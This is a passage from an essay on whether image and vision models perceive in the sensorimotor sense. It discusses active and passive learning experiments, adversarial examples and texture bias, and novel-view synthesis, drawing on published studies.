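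Suppose that moving left is worth 5 and moving right is worth 3, but a network wrongly estimates that moving right is worth 6. If the network controls the moves, it moves right, scores less than it estimated and lowers the estimate. If it is the passive network, and the active network correctly rates left higher, the data contain very few moves to the right. The passive network's error can then persist, and when it later plays, it moves right every time. The two networks disagreed about the best move in over 75% of situations, even though they tended to agree on the value of the moves that the active network usually made.

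Ostrovski and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. The formula trains a network partly on its own estimates, which might magnify errors, so they used the active network's estimates in the passive network's targets. This closed only a little of the gap. Making the active network play more random moves considerably improved the passive network's performance relative to the active one's, as expected if the problem is moves that are rare in the data. Additional training on the same data made the passive network worse.

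In another version, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained network, froze the original and let it go on playing while the copy learned from its games. The copy began with the same skill as the original, but its play quickly deteriorated in all but the easiest games. They attribute this to the way neural networks generalise. Adjusting the estimates for common moves also shifts those for rare moves, and nothing in the data corrects the shift.

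A passive network did far better when it learned to copy its partner's estimates, which cover every move, including those the partner didn't make. In some games the gap between the two networks disappeared, although the passive network still had no control over what it saw. This suggests that it had mainly lacked information about the moves it was inclined to make. The gap also shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive network's data came from its own play, and it vanished at 50%.

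This account gives little reason to expect an image classifier to fail, because a classifier does not choose between moves and every training picture comes with the right label. It applies more directly to robots that learn from recorded demonstrations. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) compares such robots to the passive kitten, though their data may include the operator's motor signals. But the passive Atari player had a complete record of its partner's moves and still failed, so a record of someone else's actions is not always enough to learn how to act.

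Passive learning sometimes succeeds at this. The network in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment succeeded by copying an expert's choices, so it did not need to estimate the value of moves the expert avoided. Ostrovski and colleagues also note that earlier researchers succeeded with passive learning on Atari using a fixed set of 200 million recorded steps. The networks in the tandem experiments drew on only the latest million.

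### Building towers by trial and error

*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trial and error would give a multimodal language model a more general understanding of physics. The study used Qwen3-VL-8B, an existing model with 8 billion weights, and pictures of two to four stacked blocks from a physics simulator. In one task, the model judged whether a tower was stable. In the others, it gave one or two numbers for how far to move a misplaced block.

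One group of models learned by reinforcement. For each picture, the model wrote 16 answers, a program scored them, and training made the better answers more likely. The other group learned to reproduce the best answer for each picture. Both groups trained on 10,000 pictures per task for 10,000 steps, adjusting the same small set of added weights. In the table, the highest possible score is 1 for judging stability and 20 for moving a block.

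| Trained on | Tested on | Trial and error | Shown the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging stability | Judging stability | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Centring the top block | Centring the top block | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Centring the top block | Judging stability | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Judging stability | Centring the top block | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Centring the top block | Centring a block that lies beside the tower | −0.2 | −0.3 |
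| Lifting a block onto the tower (two numbers) | Centring a block that lies beside the tower (one number) | 5.4 | 19.3 |

Trial and error had no consistent advantage. The score of 5.4 was low partly because the model kept giving two numbers when the task required one, and counting only valid answers raises it to 12.8. The failure to centre a block beside the tower after learning to centre one on top is more telling, because the two tasks differ mainly in how far the block has to move. On 100 photographs of real wooden towers, models trained to judge stability by trial and error were right 60% of the time and those trained on the best answers 59%, both below the human average.

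A simple readout could recover a tower's stability and the top block's offset from the models' internal activity even before this training. The models therefore had the information they needed but did not use it in new tasks. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training taught the models task-specific shortcuts.

The result is good evidence against the idea that any kind of feedback on a model's own answers will produce general physical understanding. It is weak evidence about control over input, because neither group controlled what it saw. The next picture was the same whatever the model answered, and in the main experiment the model never saw the tower that resulted from its move. In a version with three pictures, the model saw the results of two earlier moves, which it had not chosen, before making its own. It learned this task but could not then do the single-picture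 version.

Trial and error did have one possible benefit. When the researchers used it to teach an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two tasks in succession, the model could still do both afterwards. The version trained on the best answers quickly got worse at the first task, though it managed reasonably well if the two tasks alternated.

### Learning from where somebody else looked

Control also determines which pictures a learner gets, and a passive network can benefit from somebody else's choices. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (Yu, Aubret and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 38 toddlers who wore head cameras and eye trackers while playing with their caregivers and 24 toys. The researchers cropped each frame to the part the toddler was looking at, and trained networks to give similar codes to crops close together in time.

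A simple classifier using the resulting features identified the toys with 86.3% accuracy. Patches of the same size cut from random places in the same frames gave 73.6%, and patches from the middle of the frame gave 83.8%. Most of the advantage over random patches therefore came from where the toddlers pointed their heads, and their eye movements added a little more.

Networks trained on individual toddlers' views also did better on average than those trained on individual adults' views. Toddlers looked longer at toys they were holding, which often gave them several views of one toy in a row. But even the youngest toddler was a year old and already experienced at looking, so the results do not show how a beginner would choose what to look at.

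In *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning*, Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues (2025) trained networks on about 3,600 hours of head-camera video from adults. Cropping the frames around the point of gaze raised accuracy on ImageNet from 49.0% to 50.6%. On five datasets that require finer distinctions, such as between car models, average accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.9%, but more than half of that gain came from one dataset of cat and dog breeds. Eye trackers had recorded gaze for only 45 hours of the video, and another network predicted the rest. So predicted gaze can provide some of the benefit of looking in the right place.

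### What passive learners get from a child's or a chick's view

Models trained on children's recordings show how much a network can learn without controlling its own input. One such model, CVCL, learned from video and speech recorded by a single child's head camera, 61 hours in total according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026). *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) reports that CVCL matched words to pictures from the child's surroundings about as accurately as image-text models such as CLIP. It was much weaker with objects on a plain white background, even when they belonged to categories in its training data.

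In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network that learned more from such video, using 868 hours of head-camera recordings from 34 children. The network received one frame and a random 10% of another from a fraction of a second later, and had to fill in the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the few patches from the second mainly add information about how things and the camera have moved.

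The researchers find an object's outline by shifting one patch of it and seeing which other parts of the predicted picture move too. They measure depth by having the network match points between a left-eye and a right-eye view, and it correctly identified the further of two points more than 90% of the time. The network was competitive with systems trained on labelled data at tracking points between real video frames. A version trained on 132 hours of video from one child did about as well on most tasks.

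The network had no record of the children's movements, and Aw and colleagues say that the shifted patches stand in for actions. The results are strong evidence that a passive learner can acquire much of what a viewer needs to know about motion, depth and object boundaries. But the children had chosen what to look at, approach and pick up, so the network did not have to discover which views were useful.

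Experiments with simulated chicks depend less on a skilled viewer. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared networks with 35 real chicks. The chicks had spent their first week with a single object on a screen, which rotated through only 60 degrees, and they later recognised the object from 11 new ranges of viewpoint. The researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber, moved a simulated camera around it and trained networks on 10,000 of the camera's pictures.

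Five training methods gave accuracies between 68.5% and 82.6% on new views, where guessing would give 50%. The best of the smaller networks, which had 10 layers, reached 88.9%. Part of this success came from the networks' built-in structure, since an untrained network with 34 layers scored 76.1%. But the 10-layer network had scored 60.1% before training, so most of its ability above chance came from what it saw. The final test also used a classifier trained on labelled views of both objects, help the chicks never had.

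These networks learned from separate still pictures, without their order or any record of how the camera had moved. The pictures covered the chamber broadly and were not based on any particular chick's choices. Recognising an object from new angles therefore doesn't seem to require control over the input, a record of movement or an expert's choice of views. It may still require varied views, which here came from a moving camera. Training a network on pictures from a fixed camera in the same chamber would show how much the movement contributed.

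### Control or better data

Bowers and colleagues had criticised the use of object-recognition networks as models of human vision, partly because of how researchers compare the two. Rothkopf, Bremmer and colleagues (2023), in *Models of vision need some action*, replied that this criticism overlooked "a much more fundamental limitation", the neglect of action and interaction. The chick and head-camera models did learn a good deal about objects and space without acting. This answers the objection for recognition, but it does not show that such networks are good models of how animals come to see, because animals have to obtain their own views. Jochen Triesch, a co-author of the reply, also worked on the experiments with gaze and object handling, which support a modest version of the objection. Networks in those experiments learned better when they had information about what an active viewer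 did, even though they did not act themselves.

For networks, it is fairly clear that control can improve learning only through the data it produces, because training changes their weights only in response to data. Two networks that start with the same weights and receive the same pictures, movement records and targets in the same order will end up identical, apart from rounding errors, even if only one of them was steering the camera. The paired Atari players could diverge because they started with different weights.

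But the best data for one learner may not be the best for another. The active Atari player produced games that corrected its own errors but not its partner's. To record the right games for the partner in advance, someone would have had to know which errors it would make. Control is an easy way to get data that fits a learner's errors, and it seems to matter most when a system is learning to act. In object recognition, an active viewer seems to benefit mostly from varied and well-chosen views, and a passive network can be trained on views collected by another viewer.

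If two networks ended up identical, only a version of the sensorimotor account that requires a history of interaction could count one as a perceiver and not the other.

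## Adversarial examples and texture bias

An image classifier can mistake a plastic turtle for a rifle from almost any angle. No sighted person would do that, which might suggest that the classifier does not see. A supporter of the sensorimotor account could attribute the error to training on still pictures, from which the classifier could not learn how a turtle's appearance changes as one moves around it. This argument includes two claims that could each be true without the other. The first is that passive training produces these errors, and the second is that a system that makes them does not see.

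### How tiny changes add up

An adversarial example is an image changed, within a fixed bound, to raise a model's error. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual bound, under which no pixel value may change by more than *ε* on a scale from 0 to 255. If *ε* is small, a person still recognizes an elephant in the changed image, but a network may classify it as a clock with high confidence.

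A simple model shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it scores how clock-like a picture is by multiplying each pixel value by a weight *w* and adding up the results. To raise the score as far as the bound allows, an attacker adds *ε* to every value with a positive weight and subtracts *ε* from every value with a negative one. The score then rises by

Δ = *ε* × *n* × (average size of *w*),

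where *n* is the number of values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. Let the values run from 0 to 1, the average weight be 0.01 in size, and *ε* be 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The score rises by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a clock, this takes the probability from 5% to 95%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If every weight were 0.01 in size, they would typically shift the score by only about 0.015.

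Real networks are not linear, but attackers can use much the same method. They calculate how the error changes with each pixel value, then shift every value slightly in the direction that increases the error.

This calculation does not depend on how the model got its weights. A network that learned by steering its own camera would have just as many pixels, and if its weights were similar, it would be just as vulnerable to adversarial examples. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if ordinary noise causes it to make some errors. Even if that is right, people and networks may have different ones.

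### Shape against texture

A second kind of odd error occurs without an attacker. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures in which an object's shape conflicts with its texture, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers gave the same pictures to four networks. They defined shape bias as the number of answers that matched the shape, divided by the number that matched either the shape or the texture.

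People's shape bias was 95.9%, while the networks' ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet). ResNet-50, which many later studies use, scored 22.1%. One reason the networks scored lower is that naming the object in a photograph seldom requires recognizing its shape. A network that could only add up evidence from 9-by-9-pixel patches still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary test photographs.

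The sensorimotor account suggests a deeper reason for texture bias. It identifies an object's visual shape with the way its appearance changes as the object or the viewer moves, and a still image contains no such changes. The texture of elephant skin, by contrast, is visible in any small patch.

*A Sensorimotor Perspective on Grounding the Semantic of Simple Visual Features* (Laflaquière, 2018) applies this idea to edges. It starts from O'Regan and Noë's point that an eye moving along a line keeps receiving the same signals. Laflaquière simulated an eye with 25 sensors that made 1,000 random movements over each of 2,000 patches of graded shading. The program had no information about where the sensors were or how they encoded light, but it correctly found the direction of movement that left the signals unchanged. Laflaquière argues that a collection of still inputs could reveal that edges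 are common, but not what makes them special, unless a person builds in knowledge of the sensors.

Image networks have built-in knowledge of how their inputs are arranged. Their pixels arrive in a known grid and on a common scale, so a network can find an edge by comparing neighbouring pixels. Laflaquière's argument is therefore much stronger for a robot that starts without this knowledge than for an image classifier. He mentions adversarial examples as a weakness of machine vision but does not blame them on a lack of movement.

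Networks can learn to rely on shape from still pictures, without movement. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

### What else changes the bias

Later work has produced human-like scores in several ways without letting the network move. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on still pictures that imitated a person's sight from birth to the age of 25. The pictures started blurred, with little colour and only strong contrasts, and gradually became normal. Shape bias rose from 0.34 to 0.90 in the version that most favoured shape. The gradual growth in sensitivity to contrast contributed more to this bias than the blur did.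 A balanced version also resisted attacks better, with 39% accuracy under one strong attack, compared with 11% for a network trained on normal pictures.

Scale may help too. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023) reported that their model had the most human-like balance of shape and texture up to that time. But scale cannot be the whole explanation, because a much smaller network trained on input that imitates a child's sight did slightly better.

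Another possible explanation is the training objective. A network that learns to generate images must get the whole object right, whereas a classifier can succeed by recognizing distinctive patches. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports shape biases of 92% to 99% for three image generators used as classifiers. Wolff, Klein and colleagues dispute this explanation in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026). Imagen, the generator with the highest score, shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. They found that blurring the test pictures was enough to raise the shape bias of OpenCLIP, an image-text model, from 60% to 96%. The pictures it got wrong also overlapped more with those that people got wrong. They point out that the human eye and early visual processing also filter out fine detail when a picture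 appears only briefly.

Blurring removes texture cues, so a higher score does not prove that the model has learned anything about shape. But OpenCLIP's accuracy on distorted pictures fell only from 78% to 72%, the human average, so it must already have been able to use coarse shape.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, separated the objective from the other differences. They trained one kind of network to do both jobs, using the identity

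log *p*(*x*, *y*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*) + log *p*(*x*),

where *x* is an image and *y* its label. The first term on the right rewards correct labels, and the second rewards giving real images a high probability. As the researchers put more weight on the second term, shape bias rose steadily, to nearly 0.7 in the best mixed networks. The generative objective therefore does seem to help, although Wolff and colleagues' result shows that a high score doesn't require it.

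| System | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | 0.22 |
| ResNet-50, repainted photographs | 0.81 |
| ResNet-50, imitation of a child's developing sight | 0.90 |
| Classifier with 22 billion weights | 0.87 |
| Mixed classifier and generator | about 0.7 |
| Imagen | 0.99 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.60 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred test pictures | 0.96 |

All of these networks were trained passively, yet their scores cover almost the whole range, so passivity cannot explain why some rely on texture and others do not.

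In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that the shape-bias score does not measure overall accuracy, so a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. They also found that people agreed much less about the textures in Geirhos and colleagues' pictures than about the shapes. People's shape-bias score of 96% may therefore be partly due to textures they could not make out.

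A model can also have a high shape bias and still recognise shapes poorly. Lu, Thorat and colleagues tested models on images in which the parts of a natural scene together form a familiar shape, which people recognise easily. A network trained on repainted photographs recognised only 14% of the shapes. Two large multimodal models, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, recognised 15% and 21%, even though they were told to look for a shape. The best network trained on images that mimic a child's developing sight recognised 36%.

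### What multimodal models still get wrong

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found that most multimodal language models had a shape bias between 53% and 74% when they answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers could move one model's score between 49% and 72% by changing only the wording of the instructions, with little effect on its accuracy. So a low score partly reflects which evidence a model uses to answer, and the model may still have information about shape.

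Newer models have trouble judging how things are arranged in three dimensions, a task closer to the sensorimotor theorist's concern. In *CueClash* (2026), GPT-5.5 was right 96% of the time when a cue in the flat picture pointed to the correct answer, but only 61% of the time when the cue was misleading. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 94% and 69%. Asking GPT-5.5 to reason step by step made almost no difference.

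These errors fit the idea that the models have learned more about pictures than about the space the pictures show. But some of the errors seem to come from the models' reasoning, because Gemini 3.6 Flash had a smaller gap of the same kind when it received only written measurements of the picture and no image.

### Useful features that break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation of adversarial examples that does not involve movement. They argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the label well, though a tiny change can disrupt or reverse them. People do not notice these patterns, but a network uses them because they reduce its errors.

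Their main evidence comes from networks trained on mislabelled pictures. The researchers altered a photograph of a dog, for example, until a network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. Networks trained only on such pictures classified ordinary photographs well, so the alterations must have contained real information about cats. When the researchers instead removed the fragile patterns from the training pictures, networks became harder to fool but less accurate.

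This is strong evidence that many of the errors come from learning predictive patterns in the photographs that people do not use. This explanation does not cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use such patterns from attacks that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

A sensorimotor theorist could accept all this and say that movement would expose the fragile patterns. A pattern that depends on exact pixel values might vanish when the viewer takes a step, while the cat's shape would remain.

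### Whether a change of viewpoint defeats an attack

Two groups tested something close to that suggestion in 2017. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered pictures of stop signs and photographed them from two distances. With one attack, a detector found 29% of the altered signs and 65% of the unaltered ones at half a metre. At 1.5 metres, the attack had almost no effect, as the detector found 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. The researchers concluded that a car approaching the sign would identify it correctly most of the time.

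The evidence was mixed even then. The detector also missed most of the normal signs at the greater distance, and one attack on a different network worked better from further away. Lu, Sibai and colleagues asked whether someone could build an example that would work from most viewpoints.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that someone could. An ordinary attack raises the probability of the wrong label for one image. Theirs raises the average over many random changes *t* of distance, angle, lighting and camera noise. It looks for the altered object *x′* that maximises

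E[log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x′*))] − *λ* E[*d*(*t*(*x′*), *t*(*x*))],

where *y* is the label the attacker wants, *x* is the original object, *d* measures how different the two look, and *λ* sets the penalty for visible changes. They 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern chosen in this way, and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier called it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else that was wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. It had no trouble with an unaltered print. Later that year, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, also made physical objects that fooled detectors.

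So a variety of views does not protect a classifier from an attacker who has planned for it, although Athalye and colleagues found that the attacker generally has to make a more visible change to fool the classifier across a wider range of views. A recent defence for multimodal models has a similar limit. Malik (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that randomly changing a picture before the model receives it restored accuracy from near zero to about the level of models trained to resist attacks. But Buckner, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, notes that rotating or cleaning up images had defeated only some of the early attacks, and that researchers soon found more resilient ones.

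The turtle is weaker evidence against the sensorimotor account itself. The classifier processed each photograph separately. It had no control over the next view, and it could not compare the changes in the object's appearance with those a rifle would have shown. As Rafiee and Sutton say, agents often move their heads to resolve an ambiguity in a scene.

Systems that can move to get new views have an advantage against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns placed in a scene. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) describes a system that moves its camera to reduce the uncertainty these patches cause. Its successor, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), describes a system that learns how to move and also reduces the harm from patches. Combining views can help even when a system doesn't control them. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that tracking objects from frame to frame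 made a driving system harder to attack, but that carefully made attacks still worked.

### People and robots

Adversarial changes can also influence people, who are active perceivers, and this weakens the case against passive training. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two almost identical versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. One version contained adversarial changes that pushed neural networks towards the label "cat". People could look for as long as they liked, and they chose that version a few percentage points more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

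The effect in people is small. The altered signal tips their choice between two otherwise equal options, but they still recognise the main object in the picture, whereas in a network the signal overrides the picture's main content. The effect on people persisted even when they had unlimited time and could move their eyes freely. Earlier studies of cruder images had disagreed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often anticipate a machine's label, but *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement dropped to near chance once the experimenters controlled for superficial clues such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing two versions of the same photograph.

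Models that control robots are fragile too. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language-action policies, which take in images and instructions and output robot movements. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to conditions such as the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. *RobustVLA* (2025) also describes such policies as vulnerable to sensor noise and camera errors. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists a paper on attacking them with adversarial patches that transfer from one policy to another.

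These robots act while in use, and evidently this does not make them robust. But they learn largely from recorded demonstrations, so their failures don't show whether a robot that learned from its own experience would do better.

### From odd errors to the absence of sight

Controlling a camera could protect a network from adversarial attack only by changing its training data, because a passive network with the same starting weights and training data would be fooled by the same pictures. A network that chose its own views might select ones in which fragile patterns stop predicting the label. Researchers could test this by training one network on views it chose and a matched network on views chosen by someone else, then attacking both. The studies of texture bias varied the pictures, the objective and the size of the network, but not whether the network chose its own views.

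The inference from odd errors to the absence of sight is even weaker, because such errors show only the limits of a system's skill. A missile that follows a decoy flare is following the wrong target, but it is still tracking something, and the man in the prism spectacles saw a street even though its walls seemed to slant.

Removing the errors would not make a passive model a perceiver on the sensorimotor account either. OpenCLIP matches people's shape bias when its pictures are blurred, but it still cannot move a camera. A sensorimotor theorist who took texture bias as proof that networks do not see would have to change her mind once blurring brought the model's shape bias to the human level. A better argument for her is that the model does not explore, which would be true even if it never made a mistake.

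## Unseen sides of objects and the synthesis of new views

A tomato on a table looks like a whole, solid thing, although only its front is in view. This sense that an object's unseen parts are there is called perceptual presence. For an image model, it is a different problem from recognition, because a photograph of the front does not contain the back. Generative models can now produce a picture of the back, but whether this gives them anything like a person's sense of the whole tomato depends on what presence is.

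### How a hidden side can seem present

Noë's puzzle about whole scenes is that people sense a complete, detailed scene though they take in only a little of the detail at any moment. He argues that the rest seems present because people have access to it through their sensorimotor skill. For example, they can turn round to see how many bookshelves are in the room. On this explanation, the back of the tomato seems present because the viewer has a practical grasp of how leaning over or turning the tomato would reveal it.

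Noë takes from Gibson the related point that movement lets an animal distinguish things that are hidden from things that have been destroyed. If an animal loses sight of an object by stepping sideways, it can step back and see it again, which it can't do if the object has been destroyed.

O'Regan and Noë apply the same idea to shape, which they treat as the set of an object's possible distortions. Seen from a distance and tilted at an angle *θ* from face-on, their coin projects an ellipse whose width is cos *θ* times its height, so at 60 degrees it looks half as wide as it is tall. A tomato's outline hardly changes as the viewer moves around it, but new surface appears at one edge as old surface disappears at the other. Touch follows different laws, since a hand can close around the tomato and feel most of it at once.

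One might object that a person also knows how to walk into the next room, yet the next room does not look present in the way the tomato's back does. Myin and colleagues give two conditions that help explain the difference. Presence requires that stimulation change systematically when the perceiver moves ("bodiliness") and when the surroundings change ("grabbiness"). The slightest movement of the head changes what shows at the tomato's edge, and if the tomato rolls, the viewer will notice. A chair behind a wall meets neither condition. These conditions make presence a matter of degree, which seems right, but they leave open how much access is enough.

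### A function from camera movement to picture

Novel-view synthesis means generating an image of a scene from a viewpoint that is not in the input. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-1-to-3*, write the operation as

new image = *f*(*x*, *R*, *T*),

where *x* is a single picture, *R* is the change in the camera's rotation and *T* is the change in its position.

To learn *f*, a network needs posed images, meaning pictures with known camera positions. Liu and colleagues took more than 800,000 3D models of objects and rendered each one from 12 random viewpoints, with the camera always pointing at the object's centre. Any two pictures of the same object made a training example. The software could calculate *R* and *T* exactly because it had placed the camera.

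They started from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on web pictures. It had learned what chairs look like from many sides, but nothing in its training recorded how one view relates to another, and when asked for a chair it mostly drew one facing forward. Further training added control of the viewpoint. At each step, the program compresses the target picture into a code, adds random noise *ε* to get a noisy code *z<sub>t</sub>*, and adjusts the network to reduce

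E‖*ε* − *ε*<sub>θ</sub>(*z<sub>t</sub>*, *t*, *c*(*x*, *R*, *T*))‖².

Here *t* is the noise level, *c* is a summary of the input picture and the camera change, and *ε*<sub>θ</sub> is the network's estimate of the noise. The program produces a new view by removing noise in steps, as video generators do, with *c* as a guide. Different starting noise can lead to a different picture.

So *f* is not strictly a function, because a function has only one output for each input. *Stable Virtual Camera* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes regression models, which compute a single answer, from diffusion models, which learn a probability distribution over possible new views and draw samples from it. The two behave alike where the input determines what the new view must contain, but differ where it does not, as at the back of the tomato.

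### How accurate the new views are

The Generative Query Network was an early system of this kind. *Neural scene representation and rendering* (Eslami and Rezende, 2018) introduced it with the example of a person who sees three legs of a table and infers that there is probably a fourth. The network received pictures of a simulated scene, along with the viewpoint of each, and predicted how the scene would look from another viewpoint. It also learned regularities shared by many scenes, such as typical shapes and symmetries (Eslami, 2018). A model has to rely on such regularities when no input picture shows the side it must draw.

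Researchers usually score new views by their peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the average squared error against the real picture is *E*, then PSNR = −10 log₁₀ *E* decibels. A score of 20 dB corresponds to a typical error of 10% of the full range, and 10 dB to about 32%.

Zero-1-to-3 scored 18.4 dB on scanned household objects, while the next-best method in its comparison scored 8.9. On cluttered scenes of 20 objects each, it scored only 10.4. Two years later, Stable Virtual Camera scored 20.7 dB from one picture of a scanned object, but between 11.3 and 15.3 dB on five collections of real scenes when the camera moved far from the original view. On the hardest collection, its score rose from 11.3 dB with one picture to 14.7 with nine.

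A single photograph also doesn't determine the scale of the scene. A doll's house and a real house can look identical in a picture, but moving the camera ten centimetres changes the view of the doll's house far more. Gao and colleagues therefore tried several scales for each single-picture test and kept the one that gave the best score, which makes these results somewhat generous. A person gets information about scale by swaying her head, but the model has to be given it.

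*UniView* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far away each pixel is, places the pixels as coloured points in space and projects the points into the new camera's view. It then projects the result back to the original camera to find and remove points that should be out of sight. A video generator guesses what belongs in the remaining holes. The table compares *UniView* with Stable Virtual Camera on three collections of real scenes, using Yu and colleagues' own tests.

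| Collection | Stable Virtual Camera | UniView | UniView's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO3D (everyday objects) | 17.6 dB | 20.0 dB | 10% |
| RealEstate10K (mostly interiors) | 17.0 dB | 21.7 dB | 8% |
| DL3DV (varied, larger scenes) | 14.3 dB | 15.8 dB | 16% |

However, PSNR is a poor measure of how well a model predicts hidden surfaces. Suppose the back of a box is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A model that always predicts grey (0.5) is never right, but its squared error is 0.25, which gives a score of 6 dB. A model that predicts black half the time and white half the time is right in half of all cases, but its average squared error is 0.5, which gives 3 dB. A low score can therefore result from a sharp, sensible prediction that happened to be wrong.

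On WorldScore, a public benchmark for generated scenes, UniView scored 91.6 out of 100 for three-dimensional consistency in July 2026, and the best rival listed scored 92.8. These scores measure whether the generated views agree with one another, which they can do without matching the real place. Chen, Wewer and colleagues (2026) found in *SemanticNVS* that existing methods work well near the input view but tend to produce distorted, implausible images when the camera moves far from it. Adding features from an existing recognition model improved a standard measure of image quality by 5% to 15%, which suggests that guessing an unseen part depends on recognising what kind of thing it belongs to.

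### Good pictures without a grasp of viewpoint

Some recent models learn without any record of camera positions. They infer a code for the camera's position from the pictures, then use it to rebuild a view. *RayZer* (2025) reports that its model did about as well as methods that had such records, or better.

Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann (2025), in *True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis is Transferable*, tested whether such a code describes a viewpoint. If it does, the code for a camera path in one video should produce the same path in another scene. RayZer's codes failed this test, because the same codes produced different camera paths in different scenes. The model had learned how to blend the views it already had, and this blending did not transfer to other scenes.

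Their own model, XFactor, begins training with only one input view, so it cannot blend views. The researchers also cover complementary parts of the same two frames to make two pairs that have the same camera motion but share few pixels. The model must infer the motion from one pair and use it to predict the second frame of the other, so copying pixels into the code does not help. The resulting codes do transfer between scenes, and they correlate strongly with real camera positions even though the researchers gave the model no geometry.

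This matters for the sensorimotor account because a contingency is a general law. A step to the left must change the view by the same rule whether the object is a tomato or a house. RayZer shows that accurate pictures are weak evidence that a model has learned such a law, and XFactor shows that a model can nevertheless learn one from unlabelled video. *IRIS* (2026) reports closer matches to real interiors than two methods that used camera positions in both training and use, but without a transfer test, this result does not show what its model has learned about viewpoint.

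### Depth and shape in ordinary image models

Most image models do not generate new views, but they may still encode the three-dimensional layout of a scene. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) froze a range of models and trained small networks, called probes, to estimate depth and surface orientation from the models' internal activity.

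DINOv2, which learned from pictures without labels or captions, did best. A probe could recover the depth of details such as a cow's ear from its activity. Stable Diffusion came close. CLIP, an image-text model, did poorly, and its probe seemed to rely on rough rules, such as that the floor at the bottom of the picture is near. DINOv2's own training included no depth labels, so a model can evidently learn a good deal about visible surfaces from still pictures.

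The second test, of correspondence, used two pictures of the same object. The researchers matched each point in one picture to the point in the other for which the model's internal code was most similar. Most models did well when the viewpoint changed a little but badly when it changed a lot. As the change grew, Stable Diffusion and SAM, a model trained to outline objects, fell from among the best to the worst. Stable Diffusion matched one chair leg to a different one, apparently because its code combined "chair leg" with "on the right of the picture", and a different leg is on the right when the chair is seen from the other side.

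El Banani and colleagues concluded that the models were "view-consistent, not 3D consistent". They compare this with a theory by the vision scientists Jan Koenderink and Andrea van Doorn, in which people perceive shape through a set of separate views connected in a network. The image models seem to have had many of the views but few of the connections between them. O'Regan and Noë's account of shape would emphasize these connections, since they describe which view follows which movement.

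The gap found in 2024 now looks easier to close. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) reports that after models were adapted to several views of a scene, their image features could be used to match points with low error, even at extreme angles. A probe could also recover surface orientation from the features in a frame of reference shared by all the views. The earlier failure therefore probably reflects how developers trained the models more than a limit on what models can learn from pictures. But a probe shows only that the information is available, and the model may not use it.

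### Completing what is hidden

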